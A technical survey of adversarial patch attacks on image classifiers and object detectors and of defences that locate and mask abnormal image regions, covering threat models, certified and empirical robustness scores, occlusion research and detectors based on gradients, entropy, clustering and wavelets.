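# Detecting abnormal image regions as a defence against adversarial patches

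## Adversarial patches and what a defence must do about them

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make a computer vision model fail, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The patch may be a digital edit or a printed sticker photographed as part of the scene. A person would usually notice the patch and still recognise the objects around it. One family of defences relies on that visibility. Software searches the image for an abnormal area before the model processes it, then rejects the image, covers the area, or fills it with pixels guessed from the surroundings.

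The simplest target is an image classifier, which calculates a score for each class from the pixel values and labels the whole image with the highest-scoring class. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the score for "toaster", make those changes, and repeat the process a few thousand times. If the attacker only changes the pixels inside one square, the result is a patch. Ordinary training does not limit how much one small area can add to a score.

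In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues were the first to show that such a patch can work in scenes its makers have never seen. They pasted a candidate patch into many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels until the target class scored highly on average. Then they printed it on a standard colour printer. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was also on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images, and it was much less effective than the patch.

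Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) estimate in *LaVAN* that these patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions, even when the attacker knew the model. Their own patches were 42×42 squares in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the pixels, placed in a corner away from the main object. They tested 14 of them on 100 images not used to make the patches. With pixel values limited to the valid image range, the classifier gave a wrong label 78.9% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 74.1% of the time. They did not try printing the patches.

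The two groups disagreed about why this works. Brown and colleagues thought that a patch is far more salient to the network than any real object, and so outweighs the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues calculated which pixels would have to change to restore the right label, and found that in some cases they were mostly outside the patch. This matters to a defender trying to find patches by tracing which pixels influence the label.

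### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may do. Papers on patches mostly share one, which Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, write as

x' = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x''

Here x is the original image, an array of numbers between 0 and 1 with three colour values for each pixel. The map p has the same width and height, with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The attacker's content is x'', and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The first term therefore keeps the original pixels outside the patch, the second puts the attacker's pixels inside it, and x' is the image that reaches the model. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model's label for x' differs from the true label y. A(x) denotes the set of all images x' that the attacker could make from x.

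Most papers also assume that there is one patch, that it is a square of known maximum size, and that the attacker may put it anywhere, including on top of the main object. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that an attacker who may change a whole square may also leave some of its pixels alone, so a guarantee against squares covers every shape that fits inside one. The guarantee does not cover a second patch elsewhere. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) still use the same formula in *MRCert*, with different letters, so older and newer results are comparable as long as the patch sizes match.

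As a running example, take a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, a common input size for classifiers. The patch has 1,024 pixels and the image 50,176, so the patch covers about 2% of the image. Papers often report results at this size; *CertMask* (2025) uses 1%, 2% and 3% for images of this kind. The patch fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. A computer can check all of them, or check fewer, larger areas chosen so that every position lies inside at least one. But it can't check everything the patch might contain, because with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible contents has more than 7,000 digits.

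Earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause an error, mostly dealt with faint changes spread over the whole image. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε, usually written ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so a person often cannot see the difference. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on object detectors, objects that changing every pixel slightly tends not to be feasible against a web camera or a self-driving car. Placing a sticker in the scene is feasible. A patch attacker accepts that the change is visible and may alter pixels within the square by any amount, even from black to white, so defences that rely on a small ε don't obviously apply. However, the defender knows that the altered pixels are all in one place. In the running example, 98% of the pixels are genuine, but the defender doesn't know which ones.

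### Region detectors and object detectors

Much of the recent evidence comes from object detectors, which return a list of boxes marking the objects in an image, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence. An attacker can therefore cause more kinds of error in a detector than in a classifier. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, divide the attacks into hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object, and appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there.

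A defence often contains its own detector, called a region detector, which marks suspect areas of an image. It can do this without distinguishing a person from a car. Its output is a mask, a map of the pixels to cover or replace. *Segment and Complete* (2021) uses both a region detector and an object detector. A network trained to pick out patch pixels produces a mask, a second step extends the mask to a complete shape, and the software removes the pixels under it before passing the image to the object detector.

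The designer of such a defence must decide how to find the abnormal region, what to do with it, how much of the result can be proved, and how to test the defence. These choices depend on each other. For example, a detector that often flags harmless regions may be acceptable if the next step fills them in well, but not if the next step is to stop a car.

### An alarm, a repaired image or a guaranteed label

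*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "patch detection", which means finding that a patch is present and where, from "patch defence", which means cancelling its effect on the prediction. In practice, a defence can provide one of three things.

The least ambitious defence raises an alarm when it detects a suspicious image and leaves the response to a fallback. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a self-driving car that returns control to the driver. An alarm is useful only where such a fallback exists. A more ambitious defence covers or fills in the suspect area and passes the repaired image to the model, which processes it as usual. This does not ensure that the mask was in the right place or that the filling was harmless. A third kind of defence provides a guaranteed label, for which the designer can prove that no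 patch of the stated kind would have changed the answer.

A defence can be proved to raise an alarm when the label is wrong, or to give the right label. Suppose f(x) is the classifier's label for an image x, and w(x) is true when the defence raises an alarm. Certified detection holds for x if w(x') is true for every x' in A(x) that f labels wrongly, so an attacker can still cause an error but can't avoid the alarm. Certified recovery holds if the defended system, g, gives the right label for every x' in A(x). *CrossCert* (2024) sets out both notions. Neither requires the defence to locate the patch. The usual proofs work by covering parts of the image in turn.

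Recovery is a stronger guarantee than detection, but it is sometimes impossible. *PatchCensor* (2021) argues for raising an alarm instead, because a patch may cover the only part of the image that identifies the object. Recovery is also harder to certify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and Mittal certified detection for 45.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. An earlier recovery method with about the same accuracy on clean images certified 26.0%. The two percentages measure different guarantees, so they do not show that one defence is nearly twice as good as the other.

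Papers also differ on what certified detection should cover. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, require an alarm for every patched image that the model mislabels. Others require an alarm only when the patch changes the label. These definitions differ when the model already mislabels the unpatched image. For example, if it mistakes a cliff warning for a "no limit" sign, an attacker can keep that mistake and use the patch only to suppress an alarm that would otherwise have gone off. This report uses the first definition from here on.

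### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can compute gradients directly because they have the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has neither. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the two usual black-box methods, which are to query the model many times and learn from its outputs, or to build the patch against a different model and hope that it transfers.

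An adaptive attacker designs the patch with knowledge of both the model and the defence. Papers do not always distinguish these two kinds of knowledge. An attack can be fully white-box with respect to the classifier but ignore the region detector in front of it, so the patch is not optimised to look less abnormal. Chiang and colleagues found that two early defences did well against such attacks but collapsed once the attack took them into account. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the attack accounted for the defence.

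### The scores for classifiers

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system handles correctly. Researchers disagree about how to treat false alarms, which are clean images (or patch-free regions of an image) flagged as containing a patch. Xiang and Mittal count a false alarm as an error. When they made their alarm more sensitive, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 28.0% to 39.0% and clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 60.9%. Zhou and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, measure clean accuracy on the underlying classifier alone and report false alarms separately. One setting of their method, HiCert, has 82.5% clean accuracy and 82.0% certified accuracy against the 32×32 patch. It also raises an alarm on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly, so only 42.4% of all clean images get both the right label and no alarm.

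For robustness, the quantity one would like to know is the share of images that the system handles correctly whatever the patch. Chiang and colleagues write it as an average over images of the worst case over patches:

robust accuracy = E over x [ min over patch and position of 1{label is right} ]

The bracket equals 1 if no allowed patch changes the label and 0 if at least one does. A patch has too many possible contents for anyone to compute this exactly for a realistic model, so papers give an upper or lower bound instead.

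Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The evaluator runs some attacks and counts the images on which they all fail. A successful attack proves that an image can be broken, but failed attacks don't prove that it is robust, since a better optimiser or a longer search might have found a patch that works. The count can therefore include breakable images, and it can only fall as attacks improve.

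Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof covers every patch in the stated class. It errs the other way. Proof methods are cautious, and an image without a certificate may still be safe in reality. For the same system, images and definition of success, then,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Chiang and colleagues tested a certified model on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes, with a 5×5 patch (about 2.4% of the pixels). The model had 33.9% accuracy on clean images, 29.1% accuracy under attack and 24.9% certified accuracy. Its true accuracy against the worst-case patch should lie between the last two figures, allowing for some sampling error, as the attacks used only 400 images. That range is narrow, but the model classifies poorly even without a patch.

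The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under an actual patch can be much wider. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) retrains two traffic-sign classifiers to work with *PatchCleanser* (2021), a certified recovery method. Their certified accuracy was 53.5% and 60.0%, and their accuracy under an actual patch was 80.9% and 85.7%. The attacker had aimed the patch at the undefended model, so some of this gap of 25 points or more probably reflects a weak attack rather than a cautious proof, but the experiment cannot show how much.

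Evaluators normally compute certificates on test images they know to be clean, but an image that reaches a deployed system may already carry a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues prove that the standard way of certifying recovery by masking never certifies an image whose patch has changed the classifier's label, even when the defence recovers the correct one. Certified accuracy on a clean test set therefore does not show an operator which live images to trust.

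### The scores for object detectors and masks

Accuracy makes little sense for a model that returns a list of boxes, so papers on object detectors use average precision (AP). AP depends on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe the calculation in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. Boxes below a confidence threshold are discarded, and a remaining box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object's box exceeds a set value, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of remaining boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Gradually lowering the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under it. The mean AP over classes is called mAP, and "AP@0.5" means AP calculated with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

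AP under attack is an empirical score. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 object detectors against hiding attacks. The average AP for people was 30.74 out of 100 with no defence and 76.53 with NutNet, a defence that locates patches by how badly a small network reconstructs them.

IoU also measures how well a region detector has located the patch, by comparing the detector's mask with the true patch. The score is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of patch pixels the mask covers, FP is the number of pixels outside the patch that it covers, and FN is the number of patch pixels it misses. An average over a test set can either pool the pixels of all images before dividing, which gives large patches more weight, or take the mean of the scores for each image.

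A high IoU does not guarantee a good defence. In the running example, a 40×40 mask that contains the whole 32×32 patch scores 1,024 / 1,600 = 0.64, and a 32×32 mask that is 8 pixels off to one side scores 768 / 1,280 = 0.60. The first removes every adversarial pixel and some background, while the second leaves a quarter of the patch in place. Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their benchmark. NAPGuard located patches far better than any other defence they tried, and NutNet was only average at it. Yet the two had nearly the same average AP (75.94 against 76.53), and NutNet's worst-case AP was higher, at 55.79 against 46.93 for NAPGuard.

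## What natural occlusion suggests, and where the comparison fails

People easily recognise a car behind a lamp post, and image classifiers often can too. Researchers call this partial hiding occlusion, and it suggests a simple defence against patches, which McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) describe in *Minority Reports Defense*. The defender trains a classifier that gives the right label even when part of the image is covered. If the defender knows where the patch is, they can then overwrite it with a plain grey rectangle and classify what remains. The attacker controlled only the pixels under the rectangle, so they have no influence on the answer.

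The argument depends on a classifier that still works when a region is missing, and on a way to find that region. Research on natural occlusion gives fairly good reason to be optimistic about the classifier, and some reason to be optimistic about finding the region. This research is a much worse guide to what a patch does while it is still visible.

### How much hiding people and models tolerate

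In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 88,000 images in 23 classes. The images are cropped from videos in which many objects are partly hidden behind other real objects. Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a test subset of 552. The models had trained only on fully visible objects.

| Share of object hidden | People | Swin-B | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
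| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Up to half | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
| More than half | 80.0% | 77.2% | 58.7% | 55.4% |

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Swin-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each square should draw on the others. This version, the best model in the benchmark, was also trained on blends of pairs of images. It came within three points of people at both levels of occlusion. The models' ranking with objects in full view largely predicted their ranking under occlusion, so none was much better at recognising hidden objects than its performance on fully visible ones would suggest.

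The shape of the occluder matters as well as its size. Under heavy occlusion by solid grey boxes, Swin did almost as well as people, but it fell well behind them when grids of thin lines hid the same share of the image. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found the same pattern in models trained to match images with captions. They covered growing shares of each image in grey, averaged the accuracy over all levels, and divided by the accuracy on uncovered images. By this measure, one large transformer kept 78.9% of its accuracy when the grey formed larger blocks and 61.3% when it simulated rain or snow.

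This helps to explain a result from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), in which Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues cut each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and blanked half of the squares at random. The transformer DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, labelled only 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. But randomly scattered squares are a hard kind of occlusion. When Kassaw and colleagues hid up to half of an object behind a solid black box, ResNet-50's accuracy only dropped from 79.3% to 75.5%. The two tests differ in other ways, including the number of classes, but a defender who covers one 32×32 square is doing something much closer to the black-box test.

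Answering questions about occlusion seems to be harder than labelling an occluded object. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 multimodal language models on questions of this kind and found that they performed well below people. Larger models and longer reasoning did not close the gap. This is less worrying for a patch defence, which only needs the label.

### Training with random squares removed

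Training on images with holes is one way to prepare a classifier for missing regions. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) set the pixels in one randomly placed square to zero each time they fed the network a training image. On CIFAR-10 the square was 16×16, which covered a quarter of the image when no part of the square fell outside it. They had first tried removing the features that the network responded to most strongly, but random squares worked just as well.

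Occlusion was their main motivation, but the gains they reported were on ordinary test images. The error of one network on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.72% to 3.99%. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) tested occlusion directly in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, using photographs of vehicles with real objects in front of them. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, VGG-16 scored 63.0% after normal training and 75.3% after training on images with squares removed. Pasting objects, textures and noise over the training images instead raised the score to 80.8%. There were only 73 test images at this level, so each is worth 1.4 points, but it is clear enough that both methods helped.

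### Compositional networks

Kortylewski and colleagues wanted a network that could recognise that an occluder isn't part of the object, and ignore it. They kept the early layers of VGG-16 and replaced the final classification layers with a model of where an object's parts should be. The resulting network works in five steps.

1. The early layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors. Call the vector at position i f(i), scaled to length 1.
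2. The network compares f(i) with a dictionary of typical vectors μ(k), which training finds by clustering. Many of these correspond to recognisable parts, such as a tyre. The match is L(i,k) = exp(σ μ(k)·f(i)) / Z, where σ and Z are constants.
3. For each class y, the network has learned weights α(i,k,y) for how strongly it should expect part k at position i. The fit of the object model is E(i,y) = Σₖ α(i,k,y) L(i,k). Each class has four sets of weights, roughly one per viewpoint.
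4. An occluder model calculates a rival fit, O(i) = Σₖ β(k) L(i,k). Its weights β come from random photographs without the target objects and are the same at every position. There are five such models, and the best-fitting one counts.
5. The score for a class is Σᵢ max(E(i,y), O(i)), taken at its best viewpoint. The highest-scoring class wins, and the positions where O was larger form a map of the occluder.

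O(i) does not depend on the class, so if the occluder model fits better than every object model at some position, that position adds the same amount to every class's score and does not affect which class wins. The network can therefore ignore a bag or a tree in front of a car without having trained on occluded cars.

On the vehicle photographs with 60–80% hidden, the best version scored 86.3% without any occlusion in training, while VGG-16 scored 80.8% after training with the pasted occluders. The best version's maps were better for white boxes and noise than for textured boxes, and worst for natural objects. A longer follow-up, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), distinguishes between learning features that occlusion doesn't disturb and locating the occluder and discarding it. Networks that did both were the most robust.

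The advantage did not carry over to a more varied benchmark. Kassaw and colleagues found that the compositional network was the worst of their models under occlusion, with 44.0% accuracy when more than half of the object was hidden, against 55.4% for plain VGG-16. It was also less accurate on unoccluded objects, at 67.9% against 75.5%. They suspect that 23 classes in varied scenes are too much for a method developed on a few kinds of vehicle.

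*Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) takes the comparison with occlusion furthest. It describes an adversarial patch as a "maximally difficult" occluder, and tests whether compositional networks can still classify images that contain one. Its black-box attacks searched for both a harmful position and harmful content for the patch. On vehicles, with a patch of up to 10% of the image, one attack made VGG-16 misclassify 99.6% of the images it had labelled correctly, compared with 18.0% for the compositional network. On German traffic signs, with patches of up to 1%, the figures were 92.6% and 43.9%. However, the compositional network labelled only 61.7% of the clean signs correctly, against 95.2% for VGG-16, partly because speed-limit signs look alike except for their digits.

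Some robustness to occlusion carries over to patches, at least against black-box attackers. A white-box attacker could search more directly for pixels that resemble parts of the wrong class. If those pixels sit where that class would have such parts, the network treats them as part of the object rather than as an occluder.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

An ordinary occluder mostly removes evidence. An adversarial patch also adds false evidence, and the attacker chooses its content and often its position to do the most harm. Suppose, more simply than in real networks, that a classifier divides a 224×224 image into 196 squares and each square adds one point to the right class's lead over its nearest rival. A 32×32 occluder that exactly hides four squares cuts the lead from 196 to 192. To change the classification, a patch in the same place must also overcome those 192 points, so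 each of its four squares must take more than 48 points off the lead on average.

Natural occluders can also mislead a network a little. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) pasted foliage, rubble, smoke or plain grey over photographs of 196 types of car. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy much more than grey did, and attention maps showed the network's focus shifting from the car to the occluder. In tests by Kassaw and colleagues, the convolutional network ResNeXt-50 scored 57.4% when black boxes hid more than half of the object, 51.4% when the boxes contained random noise and 26.7% when they contained a zebra print. Zebra is one of the 23 classes, so the print may have acted as false evidence for that class, although they did not check this. Swin's score barely changed when zebra print replaced black.

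Optimised content is far more harmful than natural corruption. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared the two on the same ImageNet classifiers in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They divided each image into 196 squares, then either applied strong natural corruptions, such as blur and noise, to some squares or optimised the pixels of a few squares for that image. The table gives the share of previously correct labels that became wrong.

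| Squares altered | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| All 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, optimised | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 4, optimised | 87.2% | 100% |

One optimised square covering about 0.5% of the image did more damage to DeiT-small's performance than corrupting the whole picture. Four such squares, which together have the same area as the 32×32 patch in the running example, defeated the model every time.

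The models' ranking also reverses, with the transformer better than ResNet50 at ignoring natural corruption but worse at resisting an attack. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which gave little weight to the corrupted squares but shifted towards the adversarial ones. They found that Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was about as robust to patches as the convolutional networks. Choosing a model by its tolerance of natural damage could therefore leave a defender more vulnerable to patches.

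A patch's position can matter almost as much as its content. McCoyd and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a 6×6 patch, trying every position in the 28×28 image. They succeeded on 45% of the images, where an average of 41 of the 529 positions worked. Even on those images, a patch optimised for a random position would have succeeded only about 8% of the time.

### A random-noise control on an object detector

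A patch that covers part of an object would do some harm whatever its content. An evaluator can estimate how much of the damage comes from optimisation by comparing an adversarial patch with a patch of random noise. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for the object detector YOLOv5 under a hiding attack. The score is AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than AP@0.5.

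| Condition | AP | Share of objects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 0.470 | about 0.40 |
| Random noise | 0.348 | 0.525 |
| Optimised patch | 0.263 | 0.621 |

Noise alone accounts for 0.122 of the 0.207 fall in AP, or nearly 60%. The 0.40 comes from the model's recall on clean images, which may use a different confidence threshold. Even so, an "attack success rate" of 0.525 includes many objects that the detector would have missed anyway.

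These proportions would probably be very different for a small patch. The optimised patches covered 25–30% of the image, and hiding that much of it was bound to do a lot of harm by itself. Lee and colleagues also designed their method to produce varied patches quickly, rather than the most harmful one. In a separate comparison, their patches had an average success rate of 0.600, against 0.669 for a patch made the conventional way. The experiment by Gu and colleagues is better evidence of what optimisation adds because its patches were much smaller, although it tested classifiers and its natural corruptions did not remove all the information in a square.

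Lee and colleagues also retrained the detector on images with their patches attached. The share of objects it missed fell from 0.525 to 0.178 under random noise, and from 0.621 to 0.162 under the patches used in training. When they optimised new patches against the retrained model, however, it missed 0.588. Retraining therefore helped with noise and familiar patches but very little with a new attack. The low figures need some caution, because the retrained model's AP was 0.755 under familiar patches and only 0.468 on clean images, so the tests were almost certainly not equally difficult.

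### What a defender has to allow for

Covering the patch replaces false evidence with missing evidence, which models handle much better, but the classifier still has to work with part of the image hidden. McCoyd and colleagues train theirs on images with a random square covered, and give it a second input that marks the covered pixels so that it doesn't have to treat the grey covering as part of the scene. Good accuracy on whole images doesn't guarantee good accuracy on partly covered ones. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer for one of their models, its accuracy on uncovered images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its average accuracy over all levels of simulated snow, worked out from their figures, rose only from about 30% to 32%.

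The shape of the mask probably matters too. If a region detector marks scattered pixels rather than one solid area, covering them creates the fine-grained occlusion that models handle worst.

The other difficulty is that ordinary objects also look abnormal. OASIC, built by Gijzen and colleagues, works like a patch defence but has a different purpose. It compares each part of an image with features from clean photographs of cars, one photograph for each type of car, and gives unfamiliar parts a high score. It paints those parts grey, estimates how much of the image is hidden, and picks a classifier fine-tuned for about that much grey. With 20% of the image hidden, a hidden pixel scored higher than a visible one about 95% of the time, whether the occluder was foliage, smoke or rubble, although the system had no examples of any of them.

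Detecting any occluding object is useful for handling natural occlusion, but in a patch defence it means that a hand, a shop sign or a leaf can trigger the region detector just as a patch can. McCoyd and colleagues point out that stickers on road signs are common, and that people can still read the signs and often leave the stickers in place. Covering a harmless sticker may do no harm, and covering foliage even helped, but an alarm that went off at every sticker would soon be useless. To tell an attack from ordinary clutter, a region detector needs to use some property that patches have and most stickers lack.

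## Finding the region by fixed measures of the image or the network

The simplest region detectors use a formula to calculate a number for every part of the image and mark the parts where that number is too high, without learning from examples what patches look like. Some formulas measure a property of the pixels, such as how sharply brightness changes, and others measure how the network responds to the pixels. Each formula is based on a guess about what all working patches have in common.

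Some of these methods add a small trained component. Jedi uses one to refine its mask, and Saliuitl uses one to decide whether to raise an alarm. In both, a fixed measure still determines which parts of the image look suspicious.

### Sharp changes in brightness

Patches in 2018 mostly looked like dense, colourful noise. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) assumed that neighbouring pixels in a patch differ sharply over a whole area rather than along a single edge. Their method needs only the image and has four steps.

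1. At each pixel, calculate how fast the values change horizontally (a) and vertically (b), and combine the two as √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²).
2. Rescale the results so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call this map g(x).
3. Divide the map into overlapping 15×15 windows. If the average in a window is not above 0.1, set g(x) to 0 there.
4. Output x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λg(x)), with λg(x) capped at 1.

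The third step detects the abnormal regions, and g(x) then works as a soft mask. The formula darkens pixels rather than smoothing them. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of value 0.8 where g is 0.2 becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.43, and any pixel where g is above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested the classifier Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A 42×42 patch near the border of each 299×299 image cut accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and the defence restored it to 70.9%. With the defence, accuracy on clean images was 71.1%. For a 60×60 patch, the defence raised accuracy from 0.8% to 69.4%. These attacks were not designed to counter the defence, and Chiang and colleagues later broke both this method and another early one.

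### Entropy, with an example

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) used Shannon entropy to measure how varied the pixel values in a window are. The entropy is H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the share of pixels in the window with value v. In 50×50 crops, patches had a mean entropy at least about 30% higher than natural images. When the team optimised a patch from a plain starting image, its entropy quickly rose almost to the level of random noise. They suspect that a patch has to hold a lot of information in a small area, but say this still needs a theoretical proof.

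The calculation is easy to do by hand for an 8×8 window (64 pixels) with 16 possible grey levels. The pixel counts below are invented but plausible.

| Contents of the window | Pixels at each level | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat wall | 64 at one level | 0 bits |
| Sharp black and white print | 32 at each of two levels | 1 bit |
| Small print, blurred by the camera | 16 white, 8 black, 4 at each of ten greys | 3.375 bits |
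| Sunlit foliage | 8 at each of four levels, 4 at each of eight | 3.5 bits |
| Perfectly even spread | 4 at each of 16 levels | 4 bits |

For the foliage, four levels have p = 1/8 and contribute 3/8 of a bit each, and eight have p = 1/16 and contribute 1/4 of a bit each. The total is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 bits. Random noise averages about 3.8 bits, slightly below the maximum of 4, because 64 random pixels rarely spread evenly over 16 levels.

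Jedi sets its threshold at μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The weight w₁ reflects how cautious the defender wants to be, and w₂ depends on the image being checked. If clean windows average 2 bits with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the weights add up to 2, the threshold is 3.2 bits. This threshold flags the noise, but also the foliage and the blurred print. A threshold of 3.6 would flag neither of those and still flag most noise, but a patch with no more entropy than the foliage would then go undetected.

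Tarchoun and colleagues correct some of these mistakes after thresholding. They argue that high entropy in natural scenes comes mostly from edges, which produce scattered marks, so they delete scattered marks. A small trained network then fills in the remaining marks to form the shape of a patch. Deleting scattered marks should work well for the outline of a building, but probably less well for a hedge, which would produce one large, solid mark.

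Their results fit that worry. They used patches to attack person detectors on two datasets, CASIA (indoor scenes) and INRIA (outdoor scenes with high entropy). Indoors, Jedi raised AP from 39.6 to 88.2, close to the 91.5 on clean images. Outdoors, it raised AP only from 12.2 to 28.0, compared with 53.2 on clean images. For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, attacked with the patch of Brown and colleagues, Jedi raised accuracy from 39.3% to 64.3%, compared with 74.1% on clean images. The main text gives no patch size for these results.

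Jedi also located patches much better than local gradients smoothing in most of the paper's tests. On ImageNet, Jedi's mask had an IoU above 0.5 with 87.2% of Karmon and colleagues' patches, compared with 44.5% for smoothing. Smoothing did better on patches made to look like natural pictures and placed in the outdoor scenes, locating 73.1% of them compared with Jedi's 38.8%. That result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that Jedi accurately locates between 85.3% and 93.5% of patches.

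Jedi fills in the marked area and passes the image to the model without reporting an attack. *SpaNN* (2025) runs the model before and after filling in the area, and reports an attack if the label changes.

### Outliers within a single image

A threshold based on typical clean images may not suit an unusual scene. In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) instead compare each part of an image with the rest of it. They assume that a patch is both rare and unlike its surroundings.

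The method slides a 40×40 window across the image in steps of 8 pixels and turns each window's pixels into a list of numbers. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups similar windows. A window belongs to a cluster if at least a set number of windows lie within a set distance of it, or if it lies within that distance of such a window. The method treats every window outside the clusters as part of a patch and replaces its pixels with their average colour.

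On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a 38×38 patch cut accuracy from 78.4% to 38.8%, and the defence raised it to 67.1%. With a 50×50 patch, the defence raised accuracy from 4.5% to 67.4%. On Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs, it raised accuracy from 49.2% to 76.5% with the 38×38 patch.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The printed setting requires 1,201 neighbours for a cluster, but a 224×224 image has only 24 × 24 = 576 windows, so no cluster could form and the method would blank out the whole image. The setting must be a mistake or belong to larger images. The comparison with other defences is also doubtful. The paper ranks its 67.1% above 64.34% for Jedi, the same figure that Tarchoun and colleagues reported for a model with lower clean accuracy. As a share of clean accuracy, Jedi kept 87% and this method 86%.

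Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, keep the sliding window but change the measure to mutual information, which is how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in its neighbours:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) )

They report that windows on a patch have unusually high values. A window scores highly only if its pixels both vary and are related to one another. A flat wall scores zero because its pixels never vary, and so does ideal random noise, because its pixels are unrelated.

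PatchBlock then uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the windows into smaller groups. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, so the number of splits serves as an anomaly score. PatchBlock marks a fixed share of the windows, starting with the most anomalous. If that share were 10%, it would mark about 58 of 576 windows in every image, with or without a patch. The treatment of marked windows therefore matters even for clean images. PatchBlock rebuilds these windows from a simplified version of their content instead of covering them completely.

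The developers designed the method for small devices and report that it recovers "up to 77% of model accuracy" under strong attacks such as the patch of Brown and colleagues. This could mean that accuracy returns to 77% or to 77% of its original level. The figure is also a maximum, so it is a poor guide to typical performance.

### Contrast at several scales

Gradients measure contrast between neighbouring pixels, so they are small in a patch made of large, soft blobs. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) look for strong contrast at several scales. They use a wavelet transform, which separates an image into fine and coarse detail and preserves the location of that detail.

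The method turns the image grey and divides it into 2×2 blocks. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it calculates

- horizontal change: ½(b + d − a − c)
- vertical change: ½(c + d − a − b)
- diagonal change: ½(a + d − b − c)
- overall brightness: ½(a + b + c + d)

The strength of the detail is the square root of the sum of the squares of the three changes. The method averages this strength over 3×3 neighbouring blocks and marks places where the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the calculation on the brightness values, which cover larger areas, and doubles the threshold each time. Finally, it blurs the image within a mask that combines everything marked at any of the three scales.

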